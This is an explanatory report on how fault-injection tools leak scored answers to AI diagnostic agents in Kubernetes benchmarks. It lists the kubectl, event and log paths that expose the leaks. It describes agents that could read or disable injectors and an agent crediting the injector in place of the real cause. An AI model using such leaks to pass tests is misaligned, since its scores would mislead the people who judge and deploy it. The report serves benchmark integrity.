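# Leaked fault-injection artifacts in tests and training of diagnostic AI agents

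## How planted-fault diagnosis tasks work and where answers leak

A diagnostic agent is an AI agent that investigates a failing computer system and names the root cause. It uses tools to read logs, run commands, and query monitoring data. Testing or training such an agent requires failures with known causes. Real outages are a poor source because they don't repeat on demand and their causes may remain disputed. Benchmark builders therefore use fault injection, which means deliberately causing a fault in a working system. They let the system fail, ask the agent what went wrong, and score its diagnosis against their record of the planted fault, which serves as the ground truth.

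The injector, the program that plants a fault, leaves traces such as new objects, log lines or a changed setting. A trace that exists only because somebody planted the fault is an injection artifact. An artifact is a leak if the agent can read it and it reveals part or all of the scored answer. An agent takes a shortcut when it uses a leak to get the score without doing the reasoning that the task is meant to test. Ordinary outages have no injector, so skill at finding injectors doesn't help diagnose them, and a test score that includes this skill overstates what the agent can do.

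### Site reliability engineering and Kubernetes

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the work of keeping large online services running. *ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) divides failure handling into detection (noticing that something is wrong), diagnosis (finding the faulty component and the condition that triggered the fault) and mitigation (restoring the system). It describes a real incident on a commercial data platform, in which engineers shrinking a search cluster to cut cloud costs removed healthy machines by mistake. Parts of the search index became unavailable, the search database went down, and seven services that depended on it began returning errors. The alerts showed only the final effect, a high error rate on each service. The incident lasted three hours.

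The main test environments for diagnostic agents run on Kubernetes, open-source software that spreads programs over a group of machines, called a cluster, and restarts them when they fail. Each machine in the cluster is a node. Programs run inside pods, the smallest units that Kubernetes starts and stops. A deployment specifies which program a set of pods should run and how many copies to keep running. A namespace is a named partition of the cluster, which can separate an application from the monitoring tools, for example. A ConfigMap holds settings for pods to read, such as an address or a time limit. An event is a short, timestamped record that Kubernetes writes when something happens to an object, such as a pod failing to start.

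Engineers read and change all of these with a command-line program called kubectl. For example, `kubectl get pods` lists the pods. An installed tool can add its own object types. Objects of these types are called custom resources, and anyone with the right permissions can read them through kubectl like built-in objects.

That last feature matters because some injectors depend on it. One is Chaos Mesh, a chaos tool, which is an injector built for resilience testing, where engineers break parts of their own system to see whether the rest keeps working. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) explains that Chaos Mesh works through custom resources and can disturb pods, networks, storage and clocks. Chaos tools were developed separately from agent evaluation, and benchmark builders later adopted them. An engineer who starts a resilience experiment presumably wants to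 see it listed and be able to stop it, but the same visibility is a defect when the tool is used to test an AI agent.

### Fault, error and failure

Jha and colleagues borrow three terms from research on dependable computing, as does *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026). A fault is the root cause, such as a bug in the code, a broken disk or a wrong setting. An error is the abnormal behaviour that a fault produces. Many errors disappear unnoticed, but those that spread until users can see them become failures.

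In a hypothetical online shop, a checkout service calls a payment service that normally answers in 100 milliseconds, and checkout stops waiting after 250. An injector adds a delay of 200 milliseconds to the payment service's network traffic. Answers now take 300 milliseconds, so checkout gives up on them and customers get an error page when they try to pay. The fault is the delay, the errors are the timed-out calls, and the failure is the broken checkout. This type of fault is standard. ITBench includes a network-delay scenario, for which Jha and colleagues list a propagation chain of length four and a single repair step.

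The alert contains no reference to payment. The symptom appears on a different service from the fault, and diagnosis means tracing the symptom back to the fault.

### One task from start to finish

In ITBench, a controller program runs each task. For the shop, it would first deploy the application on a cluster, along with monitoring tools and a source of simulated customer traffic. Once the deployment was healthy, the controller would call the injector to add the delay. Calls to payment would then time out, the error rate at checkout would climb, and the monitoring tools would raise an alert. The controller sends its "ready" signal only after the expected alert has fired, so that every agent starts from the same kind of symptom.

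The agent starts only at this point. It receives credentials for the cluster and the addresses of the monitoring tools, looks at the alert, investigates, and submits a diagnosis. An oracle, the program or model that decides whether a diagnosis or repair is correct, compares the submission with the ground truth. Some tasks continue into mitigation, which the benchmark scores separately. At the end, the controller deletes the environment and moves to the next scenario.

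The order matters for leaks because whatever the injector created is in place before the agent runs its first command. Some kinds of planted fault are easier to disguise than others because the injector can clean up after itself and exit. For example, a wrong port number stays wrong after the program that wrote it has exited. The injector cannot do this with a delay, which must stay in force for as long as the agent works.

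Many benchmarks replace the live system with a snapshot, a saved copy of its state and telemetry (monitoring data). *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) ran a fixed set of diagnostic tools against each failing system in advance and stored the responses, on average 599 per case for one demonstration application and 1,708 for another. An agent that later calls a tool receives the stored response. Snapshots make runs repeatable and cheap, but they also preserve fault-injection artifacts unless someone filters them out.

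The collection procedure in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (2026) stores the answer alongside the telemetry. Before each incident, the collector confirms that the application is healthy and that no Chaos Mesh object remains from an earlier run. It then takes one snapshot before the fault, one during it and one after recovery. Each snapshot contains logs, events, pod states, metrics and the status of Chaos Mesh, which includes the injected target and the state of the fault. The status is kept because it proves that the fault was active when the symptoms were recorded, and the benchmark excludes any incident without it. Because the status also gives away the answer, whether the answer leaks depends on which of those files the agent can open.

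### AIOpsLab, ITBench and SREGym

*AIOpsLab* (Chen, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) contains 48 problems built on two demonstration applications, a social network and a hotel-booking site. In each problem, the agent must do one of four things: detect that something is wrong, localise the faulty component, analyse the root cause, or mitigate the fault. The agent receives a description of the task and the available tools, which by design omits the fault itself. It can query logs, metrics and request traces (records of a single request's path through the services, with the time spent in each) and run shell commands that pass a security filter.

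ITBench comes from IBM and the University of Illinois and covers SRE, compliance and cost control. For the SRE part, Jha and colleagues examined 105 real incidents and rebuilt several of the patterns in them. For example, they turned the search-cluster outage into three scenarios: one changes the database's address or port, another deletes a machine and its disk, and the third makes part of the index read-only. The version published in July 2025 has 102 scenarios, and the agents they tested resolved 11.4% of the SRE ones.

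Scores have risen since, though on different tasks and under different scoring. In May 2026, the best model scored 47% on Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), which consists of 59 SRE snapshots. GPT-5.6 Sol leads a later leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, with 56.2%.

SREGym is a live benchmark of 90 problems. Clark and colleagues define a problem as four parts,

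P = (E, I, F, O),

where E is the system environment, I the interface through which the agent observes and changes it, F the set of injected faults, and O the oracles, one for the diagnosis and one for the mitigation. In the shop, E is the cluster with the application on it, I is kubectl plus the monitoring tools, and F is the 200-millisecond delay. The diagnosis oracle checks whether the agent blamed a network delay at payment, and the mitigation oracle checks whether customers can pay again. F may also contain noises, brief disturbances unrelated to the root cause, which the agent has to tell apart from the real fault. Across the agents and models that Clark and colleagues tried, between 38.1% and 72.6% of diagnoses were correct.

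The agent should learn about F only through the misbehaviour it causes in E. A leak is a path from F to the agent that bypasses that misbehaviour. Such paths exist because the injector usually runs inside E too, and I is a general-purpose interface that shows whatever is there. Keeping the fault out of the task description, as AIOpsLab does, closes one path but leaves the one through the cluster open. According to Clark and colleagues, the injectors in both AIOpsLab and ITBench run as identifiable pods that an agent can find and disable, whereas SREGym puts its own behind a proxy.

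A code example from Chen and colleagues shows how an injector's traces can reveal the answer. The problem concerns a misconfigured port, and a single variable holds the name "user-service". The program passes that variable to the injector as the target, then checks the agent's submission against it. Any artifact that records the injector's target therefore contains the exact answer used for scoring.

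However, agents do not necessarily use a leak that is available to them. The agents of 2025 failed nearly nine in ten of ITBench's SRE scenarios, even though, according to Clark and colleagues, the fault injector was plainly visible in the environment. It is unclear from the low score whether the agents did not look, did not understand what they found, or could not learn enough from the injector's pod alone.

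### An honest investigation and a leaked answer

The agent in the shop starts with the alert "high error rate on checkout". The middle column of the table shows what it would have to read to diagnose the fault properly, and the right-hand column shows what it could learn from a Chaos Mesh object for the same fault.

| Question | Evidence in the failing system | What a leak could supply |
|---|---|---|
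| Which service is at fault? | Request traces in which checkout waits on payment while its other calls finish on time | The target: payment |
| What is wrong with it? | Payment records its usual 100 ms of work per request, while checkout measures 300 ms, so the time goes missing between them | The fault type: network delay |
| How large is the fault, and since when? | Response times that jump by about 200 ms at a particular moment | The configured value and the time of creation |
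| Could something else be the cause? | Normal processor and memory use at payment, and normal network times for other pods on the same node | No need to ask, since the object names one target |

For each entry in the middle column, an agent has to run a query and then draw an inference, which can be wrong. For example, it may stop at the first row and blame payment's code. Getting the answer from the right-hand column takes one kubectl command and no inference.

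Agents can also reach leaked fault-injection artifacts with the same tool they use to gather evidence. In SREGym, read-only kubectl commands made up 60–72% of all tool calls, and agents issued roughly 19 to 28 read commands before their first attempt at a repair. They looked mostly at pods, deployments and ConfigMaps. SREGym conceals its injectors, so these counts don't show agents exploiting a leak, but they do suggest that an agent could find one by accident during ordinary work. Listing the pods in every namespace would reveal an injector's pod. Finding a custom resource takes slightly more effort, because kubectl generally shows one only when the user asks for its type.

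### The counterfactual test

A trace is fair evidence if it would also exist had the same fault arisen naturally. This holds even if the trace makes the cause obvious, because some real faults are obvious. A trace that would not exist in that case is an injection artifact, and it is a leak if the agent can read it and it reveals part of the scored answer. For example, an idle injector pod that can plant any kind of fault anywhere is an artifact that reveals little, but it becomes a leak if its log contains "payment", the name of the faulty service.

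If a failing network switch had added the 200 milliseconds in the shop example, the request traces would look much the same, with checkout waiting on payment and payment doing its usual work, so they are clearly evidence. The Chaos Mesh object that names payment and specifies the delay would not exist, so it is clearly a leak.

*Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents* (Kuvshinova and Jin, 2026) reports such a leak. In the ITBench snapshots that involve Chaos Mesh, the correct answer is the injected fault object itself, which appears in the data the agent reads. On 19 ITBench scenarios, the agent scored 0.95 for naming the root-cause entity (on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines completeness with precision) but only 0.53 for fault localisation. Their explanation is that the labelled cause is often the visible injector, which the agent names without working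 out which service was hit first. This is direct evidence on a diagnostic agent, but it comes from one system, whose prompt included hints about Chaos Mesh faults. The paper also didn't test the agent on the same faults with the artifacts hidden, so its score without them is unknown.

Chaos Mesh did cause the delay, and an engineer whose company runs resilience experiments ought to check whether one is under way, so the agent's answer is defensible. But identifying the injector doesn't show how well the agent would diagnose a natural fault, which is what the test was meant to measure. A natural delay comes from something like a worn switch or an overloaded link, which leaves its own traces, whereas an agent investigating the planted delay can find only the injector. Clark and colleagues complain that chaos tools inject symptoms, such as dropped packets or killed pods, instead of defects,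 so the only possible "mitigation" is to stop the injector. In Artificial Analysis and IBM's version of the benchmark, a model that lists a Chaos Mesh controller alongside the true root cause loses points for a false positive. This penalty does not remove the leak, because an agent can still read the target from the Chaos Mesh object and submit "payment" without mentioning the source.

The test is less conclusive when the planted fault is itself an ordinary Kubernetes object. In one public ITBench-AA task, the shop's front page fails because a network policy, a rule about which traffic may reach which pods, blocks it. The successful diagnosis identifies that policy, `frontend-block-all-ports`. The object passes the test as evidence, because people do write bad network policies and the natural version of this fault would contain one. Its name is more suspect, because an engineer who cut off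 the front page by accident would be unlikely to give the policy a title that describes the damage. The agent needs the object to make an honest diagnosis and gets the name along with it, so a single trace can contain both evidence and a leak. Recent changes to a system's settings are similarly hard to classify, since they are often the cause of real outages.

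## Chaos-tool objects, injector pods and traces on the machine

The delay planted in the shop leaves clearer traces than a badly named network policy. A chaos tool can't undo a fault without a record of it, and Chaos Mesh keeps that record in Kubernetes. Chaos Mesh's overview of version 2.8.8 describes a controller manager, which reads experiment objects and determines how to act on them, and a daemon, which carries out the injection. The daemon runs on every node, by default with privileged access to the machine. Users create or change an object through the Kubernetes API server, which handles every kubectl command, and the controller reacts to the change. An agent with kubectl therefore reads from the same store that the benchmark wrote the fault into.

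### The NetworkChaos object

To delay payment's traffic, a benchmark would create an object like this invented one:

```yaml
apiVersion: chaos-mesh.org/v1alpha1
kind: NetworkChaos
metadata:
  name: exp-0417
  namespace: shop
spec:
  action: delay
  mode: one
  selector:
    namespaces:
      - shop
    labelSelectors:
      'app': 'payment'
  delay:
    latency: '200ms'
    jitter: '0ms'
  duration: '1h'
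```

The fields under `spec` follow Chaos Mesh's *Simulate Network Faults*, except for `duration`, which that page's field table omits. A sample on the Chaos Mesh home page sets a duration for a pod failure, and Chaos Mesh's list of data types on pkg.go.dev, the package index for the Go language, includes a duration check for NetworkChaos.

The command `kubectl get networkchaos -n shop -o yaml` prints the whole object. An agent has to know the type's name to run it, but `kubectl get crd` lists every custom type on the cluster, and "networkchaos" is easy to recognize as a fault-injection type.

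These fields closely match what SREGym's diagnosis oracle scores. The oracle is a language model that answers nine yes/no questions about the submitted diagnosis, in three groups: where the fault is, what it is, and how far it reaches. SREGym hides its injectors, so the comparison below illustrates a style of scoring, not a leak in SREGym.

| Field | What an agent learns | Question in the checklist of Clark and colleagues |
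|---|---|---|
| `selector` | The target is payment | Does the diagnosis name the component where the fault originated? |
| `kind` and `action` | The fault is a network delay | Does it identify the injected mechanism? |
| `delay.latency` | The delay is 200 ms | Does it include concrete details, such as a changed value? |
| `duration`, with the creation time | When the fault began and when it will end | None |

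The chaos-tool object alone would settle seven of the nine questions, because an agent that copies it also avoids blaming a healthy service or the wrong type of fault. The alert about checkout covers the other two, which are about the affected components and the symptoms.

The object for a fault between two services reveals more, because it identifies both ends of the broken link. An honest agent would have to work these out from failed calls. The `direction` and `target` fields restrict an experiment to traffic between two sets of pods, and the documentation's example of a partition (a complete break in communication) blocks connections from one application to another.

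With `mode: one`, Chaos Mesh picks one pod at random from those that match the selector, so if payment runs as three copies, the `spec` doesn't identify the slow one.

### From the controller to the node

The controller manager checks the new object, fills in default values, selects the pods and writes a log. An archived troubleshooting page from Chaos Mesh tells users to run `kubectl logs` on the controller's pod when an experiment fails to start, and an agent can run the same command. The amount of detail in a log line depends on the version and the type of fault. In the Chaos Mesh source code for file-system faults, which Cream walks through in *Implementing Chaos Engineering in K8s*, the controller logs the entire experiment object as it applies it. If the network code does the same, an agent searching the logs for "payment" would find the experiment without running any command that mentions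 custom resources.

Chaos Mesh also keeps a second object for each affected pod. For file-system faults, Cream describes a PodIOChaos object, which belongs to the pod and records the experiment it came from. The network equivalent, PodNetworkChaos, holds the pod's tc rules (traffic control, which can delay or drop packets), iptables rules (a firewall) and ipsets (lists of addresses for the firewall to match), according to pkg.go.dev. In version 1.2.4, Chaos Mesh clears entries from this object by their source, so each entry has to include one (pkg.go.dev, 2021). A benchmark that blocks access to NetworkChaos objects but not PodNetworkChaos objects leaves much of the same information available.

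The controller then calls the daemon on payment's node. Cream prints the 2019 code for this step. The daemon looks up the container's process, enters its network namespace, finds the `eth0` interface, and attaches a netem rule to it. A network namespace is the private set of network interfaces that Linux gives a container, and is unrelated to Kubernetes namespaces. Netem is the part of the Linux kernel that imitates a bad network. The daemon also logs the request, including the netem settings. The developers have since reorganised this code, but the current documentation still lists the netem kernel module as a requirement, so the basic mechanism has probably not changed.

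Finally, the controller records the result in the object's status, which `kubectl describe networkchaos exp-0417 -n shop` prints. Chaos Mesh's *Inspect Results of Chaos Experiments* explains that the condition `Selected` is true once the tool has found its targets, that `AllInjected` is true once the fault is active on all of them, and that a list of container records gives the name of each affected pod with its phase, "Injected". The status identifies the slow copy of payment, which `mode: one` left unspecified. An agent can also tell from the status that the fault is active now and that the object isn't left over from an earlier experiment. The same output ends with a list of events, which are a separate kind of trace.

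When the duration runs out, Chaos Mesh removes the fault and marks the experiment as finished. Benchmarks have to set a long duration or none at all, because a fault that disappeared during the investigation would ruin the task. SREGym, for example, gives its agents up to 1,800 seconds. The chaos object is therefore normally present for the whole run.

### Traces outside the custom resources

Some traces are annotations, which are free-form notes attached to ordinary Kubernetes objects. Chaos Mesh has a safety feature that restricts experiments to approved namespaces, and a user approves a namespace by adding the annotation `chaos-mesh.org/inject=enabled`. Chaos Mesh's *Configure namespace for Chaos experiments* gives a one-line kubectl command that lists every approved namespace. An agent that finds the annotation can infer that faults in that namespace are likely to be planted, which narrows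 the search in a cluster with several applications. The annotation doesn't identify the affected service or the type of fault. The feature is off by default, so many clusters with Chaos Mesh won't have the annotation.

The pod-failure experiment leaves much more revealing evidence. To make a pod fail, Chaos Mesh replaces the program in it with a placeholder that does nothing. Cream's code shows that it saves the name of the original program image in an annotation on the same pod, so that it can restore the image later. An agent that runs `kubectl describe pod` on the failing pod, as any competent investigation would, sees an image called `pause` where the payment program should be and an annotation naming the correct image. Both remain visible even if the chaos objects are hidden. The wrong image is arguably fair evidence, because a botched release could also deploy one, but a botched release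 would not record the correct image in an annotation.

Other traces are below Kubernetes, on the machine itself. The netem rule is one: `tc qdisc show dev eth0`, run inside the payment pod, would print a line with "netem" and "delay 200ms". For processor and memory faults, Chaos Mesh starts a load generator called stress-ng, and Cream's code assembles its command line from the experiment's settings. The home page's sample experiment, with two memory workers of 128 MB, would become

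`stress-ng --vm 2 --vm-keep --vm-bytes 128000000`

and a process list on the node would show both the type of fault and its size. File-system faults depend on a helper program called toda, which the daemon starts inside the target container's own process and file-system namespaces, with the affected directory on its command line. A process list from inside the container may be enough to reveal that one.

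The form of the delay is a trace too, and no access rule can hide it. Chaos Mesh's documentation gives the formula for the delay of each packet,

delay = ((rnd mod 2σ) + μ) − σ,

where μ is the configured latency, σ the jitter and rnd a random number. With a latency of 200 ms and a jitter of 10 ms, every delay falls between 190 and 210 ms. With no jitter, each packet waits 200 ms. An overloaded link would more likely produce delays that rise and fall with the traffic, so a model that has seen many planted faults could learn to recognise the flat line. Nobody has shown that diagnostic agents do this, but Clark and colleagues describe one run that makes it plausible.

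In that run, the agent noticed a gap of about 300 ms between the front end of a hotel-booking application and its profile service, although the profile service finished its own work in microseconds. From this alone, it concluded that a netem rule was adding about 150 ms in each direction at the profile service's network interface, and it proposed removing the rule. No such rule existed. The real fault was a setting that forced the programs to clean up their memory far too often, on machines with little spare capacity. This is a single run, and the guess isn't absurd in a benchmark that injects network latency as background noise. Still, a netem rule would be an odd first suspicion for an engineer at a hotel website, and the guess makes more sense if the agent expected a test.

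### Harness, LitmusChaos and ChaosBlade

Harness, a commercial platform, uses custom resources from the open-source project LitmusChaos. A sample in Harness' *Pod network loss* is a ChaosEngine object in the group `litmuschaos.io`. It contains the target's namespace, label and kind (a deployment), the experiment's name (`pod-network-loss`), and settings that include the duration in seconds. The layout differs from Chaos Mesh's, but the target, fault type and duration are just as easy to read.

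Harness differs from Chaos Mesh mainly in its pods. Chaos Mesh's daemon runs on every node all the time, so finding it reveals little more than that the cluster has a chaos tool. Harness creates pods for each experiment. The permissions in Harness' *Chaos agent installation access requirements* include creating and deleting "transient pods" to perform chaos, starting each experiment as a Kubernetes job (an object for a program that runs once and stops), and reading the logs of the pods involved. The platform also stores results in objects called chaosresults. For faults that intercept requests between services, Harness' *Common Note* describes a helper pod that exists only as long as the fault does. An agent could find such a pod with `kubectl get pods`, without knowing about custom resources, and would have an obvious reason to suspect it if it appeared at the same moment as the errors.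 A pod that had to enter the target's network namespace would also need to run on the target's node, which narrows the search further.

The tools leave similar traces on the machine. Harness' *Pod network duplication* says that the fault starts a traffic-control process with netem rules on the target container, so `tc` exposes it in the same way. To cut traffic completely, however, Harness' *Pod network partition* creates a network policy. Unless the policy's name or labels point to the tool, finding it is closer to real diagnosis, as with the policy that blocked the shop's front page.

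ChaosBlade matters here mainly because Cloud-OpsBench uses it for faults, according to Clark and colleagues. Agents in that benchmark see stored tool responses rather than a live cluster, so a trace of ChaosBlade can reach them only if one of the fixed tools recorded it when the snapshot was made.

### Which access exposes which trace

How much of this an agent can read depends on its permissions. The table applies to the shop with Chaos Mesh installed, and each level includes the ones above it.

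| Access | Example | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tools | Searching all collected logs for "payment" | Lines from the controller and daemon, if the log collector covers their namespace |
| kubectl in the shop's namespace | `kubectl get networkchaos,podnetworkchaos -n shop` | Experiment objects stored there; replaced images and their annotations |
| kubectl in the whole cluster | `kubectl get pods -A` | The controller and daemon pods and their logs; approved namespaces; experiments stored elsewhere |
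| Commands inside pods | `kubectl exec` with `tc` or `ps` | The netem rule; the file-system helper |
| A shell on the node | `ps aux` | stress-ng with its settings; with administrator rights, the firewall rules of any pod |

Restricting an agent to monitoring tools doesn't fully prevent leaks. Besides the logs, an agent may see traces of the experiment in Grafana, a program for monitoring dashboards. Chaos Mesh introduced a Grafana plug-in with version 1.0 that marks experiments on the same panels that show the application's performance. These marks are useful to engineers who run resilience tests, but if a benchmark installed the plug-in, the agent would see the answer on the graphs.

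Limiting the agent's kubectl role to reading built-in types hides the chaos tool's custom resources, but the agent can still see a replaced image. The benchmark's author can also store the experiment object in the tool's own namespace, where an agent confined to the shop's namespace can't read it.

Agents do sometimes run commands inside pods. In SREGym, `kubectl exec` made up 7–8% of the read-only kubectl commands of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex also often started temporary containers to test the network, which accounted for 19–21% of its commands that change the cluster. A temporary container in a new pod has its own network namespace, so its requests to payment would be delayed, but the rule causing the delay would not be visible from it. Many application images also lack the `tc` program. These traces are harder to find by accident than a custom resource, and an agent that finds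 one has usually suspected the network first. By the time it reads `tc` output on the right pod, it has already done most of the localisation without help from the leaked artifact.

### How far the benchmarks rely on chaos tools

Clark and colleagues report that 6 of ITBench's 36 SRE scenarios wrap a Chaos Mesh schedule. A schedule is another custom resource, from which the controller creates experiments, so an agent in those six scenarios should be able to find the fault in at least two places. They also report that MicroRemed, another live benchmark, takes all of its faults from Chaos Mesh. An agent that only read chaos objects would therefore find no answer in five-sixths of ITBench's scenarios, but could in principle find one every time in MicroRemed, depending on what the benchmark lets agents read.

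The identifiable injector pods in AIOpsLab and ITBench affect more scenarios but reveal less in each. Clark and colleagues don't report how many agents found or disabled them. Disabling the injector would be a poor way to fix a network delay. According to Chaos Mesh's documentation, the tool can no longer restore the network if its controller loses its connection to the daemon during an injection. The netem rule is already in the kernel and doesn't need the daemon, so deleting the injector's pods could leave payment slow permanently. Deleting the NetworkChaos object instead would make Chaos Mesh repair it within moments.

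### Symptoms without a defect

Clark and colleagues complain that chaos tools inject symptoms instead of defects, and their complaint applies even when agents can't see the tool. Payment's code and settings are correct and the network hardware works, so nothing in the shop needs fixing. On this view, the leak is a consequence of the design. If the experiment is the only cause, an agent that searches hard enough will find it.

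Their claim that stopping the tool is the *only* repair seems a little too strong. The netem rule belongs to one pod's network interface. Replacing the pod gives payment a new interface without the rule, which removes the delay until the tool injects it again, for example on a repeating schedule. This is still a poor repair, because the agent has learned nothing about why payment was slow.

SREGym instead plants defects: a wrong port in a service's settings, a missing environment variable, buggy application code, or an operator (a program that manages other software on the cluster) that does the wrong thing. An engineer could find each defect in the system and correct it without dealing with the injector.

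The two approaches overlap more than the argument suggests. SREGym's own list of mechanisms includes killing pods and overloading hardware with stress-ng, which Chaos Mesh also uses. One of its hardest problems imitates a failing disk by making reads on a node intermittently return errors. All nine runs without noise failed it badly, and Clark and colleagues criticise the agents for never suggesting disk-level checks such as `smartctl`, which prints a disk's own health report. But if the injector produces the errors in the operating system, the disk itself is presumably healthy and the report would show that, so running the proper check might have led an agent away from the expected answer.

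Chaos tools also have practical advantages for benchmarks. The Chaos Mesh home page presents the tool as a way to simulate problems that might occur in reality without changing how an application is deployed, and to roll them back quickly. A benchmark builder can therefore inject the same 200 ms delay in the same place for every agent and remove it in seconds before the next task. For network faults, the builder often can't plant a real defect instead. For example, there is no way to order a worn switch for a test cluster and have it wear out identically in each run. Without such tools, a benchmark would have to leave out many of the faults that occur in real systems, or wait for them to happen.

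How much the missing defect matters depends on the task. To trace slow checkouts to the network path in front of payment, an agent needs the same request traces and reasoning whether the delay comes from netem or from a failing cable. An injected delay is a reasonable test of that, provided the agent can't read the experiment object. It is a weak test of finding out why the network path is slow, and an even weaker test of mitigation, because the agent can pass by deleting the experiment object, which wouldn't exist in a real incident.

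## Event records, timestamps and telltale names

A benchmark that blocks an agent's access to the NetworkChaos object may still leave the events about it readable. Events are separate objects, and permission to read them in a namespace covers events about every type of object there, including types the agent can't read directly.

### How Kubernetes records events

The programs that run a Kubernetes cluster write events through its API server, and installed tools can do the same. Harness lists permission to create events for its chaos agent so that it can "generate and manage chaos events".

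Red Hat's reference page *Chapter 7. Event* describes the fields of the Event object. `regarding` identifies the object the event is about, `reason` is a short label, and `note` is a readable message of up to a kilobyte. `eventTime` is when the event was first observed, `reportingController` identifies the program that wrote it, and `type` is "Normal" or "Warning". If the event repeats, `series` holds a count and the time of the latest occurrence, so a hundred failed health checks can appear as one line.

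Red Hat calls events best-effort data and warns users not to rely on their timing or continued existence. A leak through events may therefore appear in one run but not the next, which would add noise to the scores of an agent that uses the leak.

Events also expire, by default after an hour. Platform9's *Kubernetes Event Disappears After 60mins* attributes this limit to the burden events put on etcd, the database behind the API server. Administrators can change the limit with the `--event-ttl` option. StarlingX's *kubernetes api-server event time to live needs to be increased*, a bug report from an open-source cloud platform, says an hour is too short for debugging. OpenShift, Red Hat's commercial version of Kubernetes, keeps events for three hours, but in Red Hat's *Events older than 3 hr are not getting purged automatically in RHOCP4*, a customer reports that some lasted longer. Red Hat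 closed the report without a fix.

Events that are kept for an hour outlast most benchmark runs. SREGym stops its agents after 30 minutes, and a fault is typically only minutes old when the agent starts, so events from the injection would remain available for the whole investigation. Events saved in a snapshot never expire.

### Events about the experiment and events about the fault

The Chaos Mesh documentation lists the nine events of a sample experiment that makes a database pod fail. All are of type "Normal". One reads "Experiment has started", and another reads "Successfully apply chaos for tidb-cluster/basic-tikv-0", which gives the affected pod's namespace and name. In the shop, the equivalent message would identify the slow copy of payment.

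An agent can see these events without knowing that NetworkChaos exists. The command `kubectl get events -n shop` lists recent events for all types of objects in the namespace, and engineers routinely run it at the start of an investigation. An agent that asks only for warnings would miss these events, because the fault-injection tool reports successful injections as normal events.

LitmusChaos, or Litmus, attaches its events to the ChaosEngine object. The documentation on pkg.go.dev lists four standard events: PreChaosCheck, ChaosInject, PostChaosCheck and Summary. Litmus writes ChaosInject just after the injection, so its timestamp is close to the time of the fault. According to an older Litmus troubleshooting page, the Summary message contains the experiment's name, but it appears only at the end of the experiment, when a diagnostic agent should already have finished. Litmus also expects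 its chaos objects to share a namespace, typically the application's own, so an agent restricted to that namespace could read these events.

Other events are legitimate symptoms. When a chaos tool kills a pod, Kubernetes records the end of the old pod and the start of its replacement, as it would if somebody had deleted it by mistake. When a tool kills only a container, the kubelet (the Kubernetes program on each node) restarts it in place and raises its restart count, as Harness explains. A natural crash has the same effect but usually also leaves an error message or an out-of-memory record, so a log that stops mid-task for no recorded reason is a weak sign of a planted fault.

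Failed probes are also fair evidence. A probe is a health check that Kubernetes runs at intervals, and Kubernetes records a warning about the pod when one fails, whatever the cause. Many network faults produce no such warning, however. According to Litmus, its network experiments degrade traffic without Kubernetes marking the pod unhealthy, unless the pod has a probe that measures latency. Kubernetes waits one second for a probe by default, so payment would still pass with its extra 200 milliseconds. The injector's own records may then be the only entries about the fault in the shop's event list, so an agent that checks the list for symptoms would find the answer there.

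| Event | Author | Would a natural fault produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Experiment has started" | Chaos Mesh | No |
| "Successfully apply chaos for", with a pod's name | Chaos Mesh | No |
| ChaosInject | Litmus | No |
| End of a pod and start of its replacement | Kubernetes | Yes, after an accidental deletion |
| Failed probe | The kubelet | Yes, if the fault is severe enough |
| Failure to download a program image | The kubelet | Yes, but the image's name may be a leak |

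### Copies that outlive the event

Many companies want to keep events longer than an hour, so tools exist to copy them. Platform9 points users to one called Eventrouter, and some log collectors can read events from the API server and forward them as log lines. Once an event is in the central log store, an agent without kubectl can find it. A search for "payment" would return the message about the successful injection.

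Chaos tools keep copies too. By default, the Chaos Mesh web interface stores event data for one week (168 hours) and experiment data for two weeks (336 hours). If a benchmark reuses the same cluster for many tasks, any agent that can reach the interface can read up to two weeks of answers.

The metric store may hold another copy. According to Litmus, its exporter publishes metrics that include the start and end time of an experiment. A public Grafana dashboard for Chaos Mesh shows active experiments and their activity events using data from Prometheus, a widely used metric store. The records must therefore already be in Prometheus, where an agent could query them even if nobody had installed the dashboard.

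The Kubernetes API lets an administrator delete all the events in a namespace with one request, but that doesn't remove these copies. The copies can also lower an agent's score, because an agent in a reused cluster may find the record of the previous task's fault and blame that. Kuvshinova and Jin saw a related problem in their live trials, where alerts sometimes carried over from one trial to the next. Partly for this reason, they didn't report a live success rate.

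### How much a timestamp gives away

A timestamp alone is rarely enough to identify a fault, but it can rule out most of the possible causes. Every Kubernetes object has a creation time, which kubectl shows as an age in its ordinary listings.

Suppose the shop has 40 services and the agent initially considers each equally likely to be at fault. Its uncertainty is log2(40), or about 5.3 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes/no question that splits the suspects in half. The agent then finds that only two services changed in the ten minutes before the alert. If the fault must be in one of them, the uncertainty falls to log2(2), or 1 bit. The agent has gained about 4.3 bits from the timestamps, roughly four-fifths of what it needs to identify the faulty service, before reading any logs or request traces.

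The condition in that calculation matters. In a benchmark it is nearly always true, because somebody planted the fault shortly before the alert. In production, a disk may have been filling up for weeks, or a certificate may expire on a day when nobody has changed anything. Let q be the probability that the faulty service is one of the two that changed, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other 38. The remaining uncertainty is

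H = −q log2(q) − (1 − q) log2(1 − q) + q log2(2) + (1 − q) log2(38).

With q = 1, this gives 1 bit, as before. With q = 0.7, an illustrative value, it gives about 3.2 bits, so the same timestamps provide 2.2 bits of information instead of 4.3. An agent deserves credit for checking recent changes first, as an engineer should. The leak is the extra 2.1 bits, which the agent gets only because the test guarantees that a recent change caused the fault.

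Test clusters also make recent changes easy to spot. Because ITBench deploys the application afresh for each task, almost every object in it would be about the same age, say 20 minutes, while an object added by the injector might be 3 minutes old. In a busy production cluster, ages range from seconds to years, and several teams may have released something in the past hour. An agent trained on many benchmark tasks could learn to start with the youngest object. This is an inference from how the tasks work, and the studies of diagnostic agents discussed so far don't measure it.

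Creation times don't show whether somebody has edited an existing object. Changing a service's port number, for example, doesn't change the service's age, although the object may record the time of the edit elsewhere in its data.

Kuvshinova and Jin's agent has a validation stage that rejects a proposed root cause if the evidence for it is later than the first alert. This rule is as sound in production as in testing, since a cause can't follow its effect. But in a test cluster the agent can also use the fact that the application was healthy after deployment. The cause must fall between that point and the first alert, and in a quiet cluster the injection may be the only event in that window.

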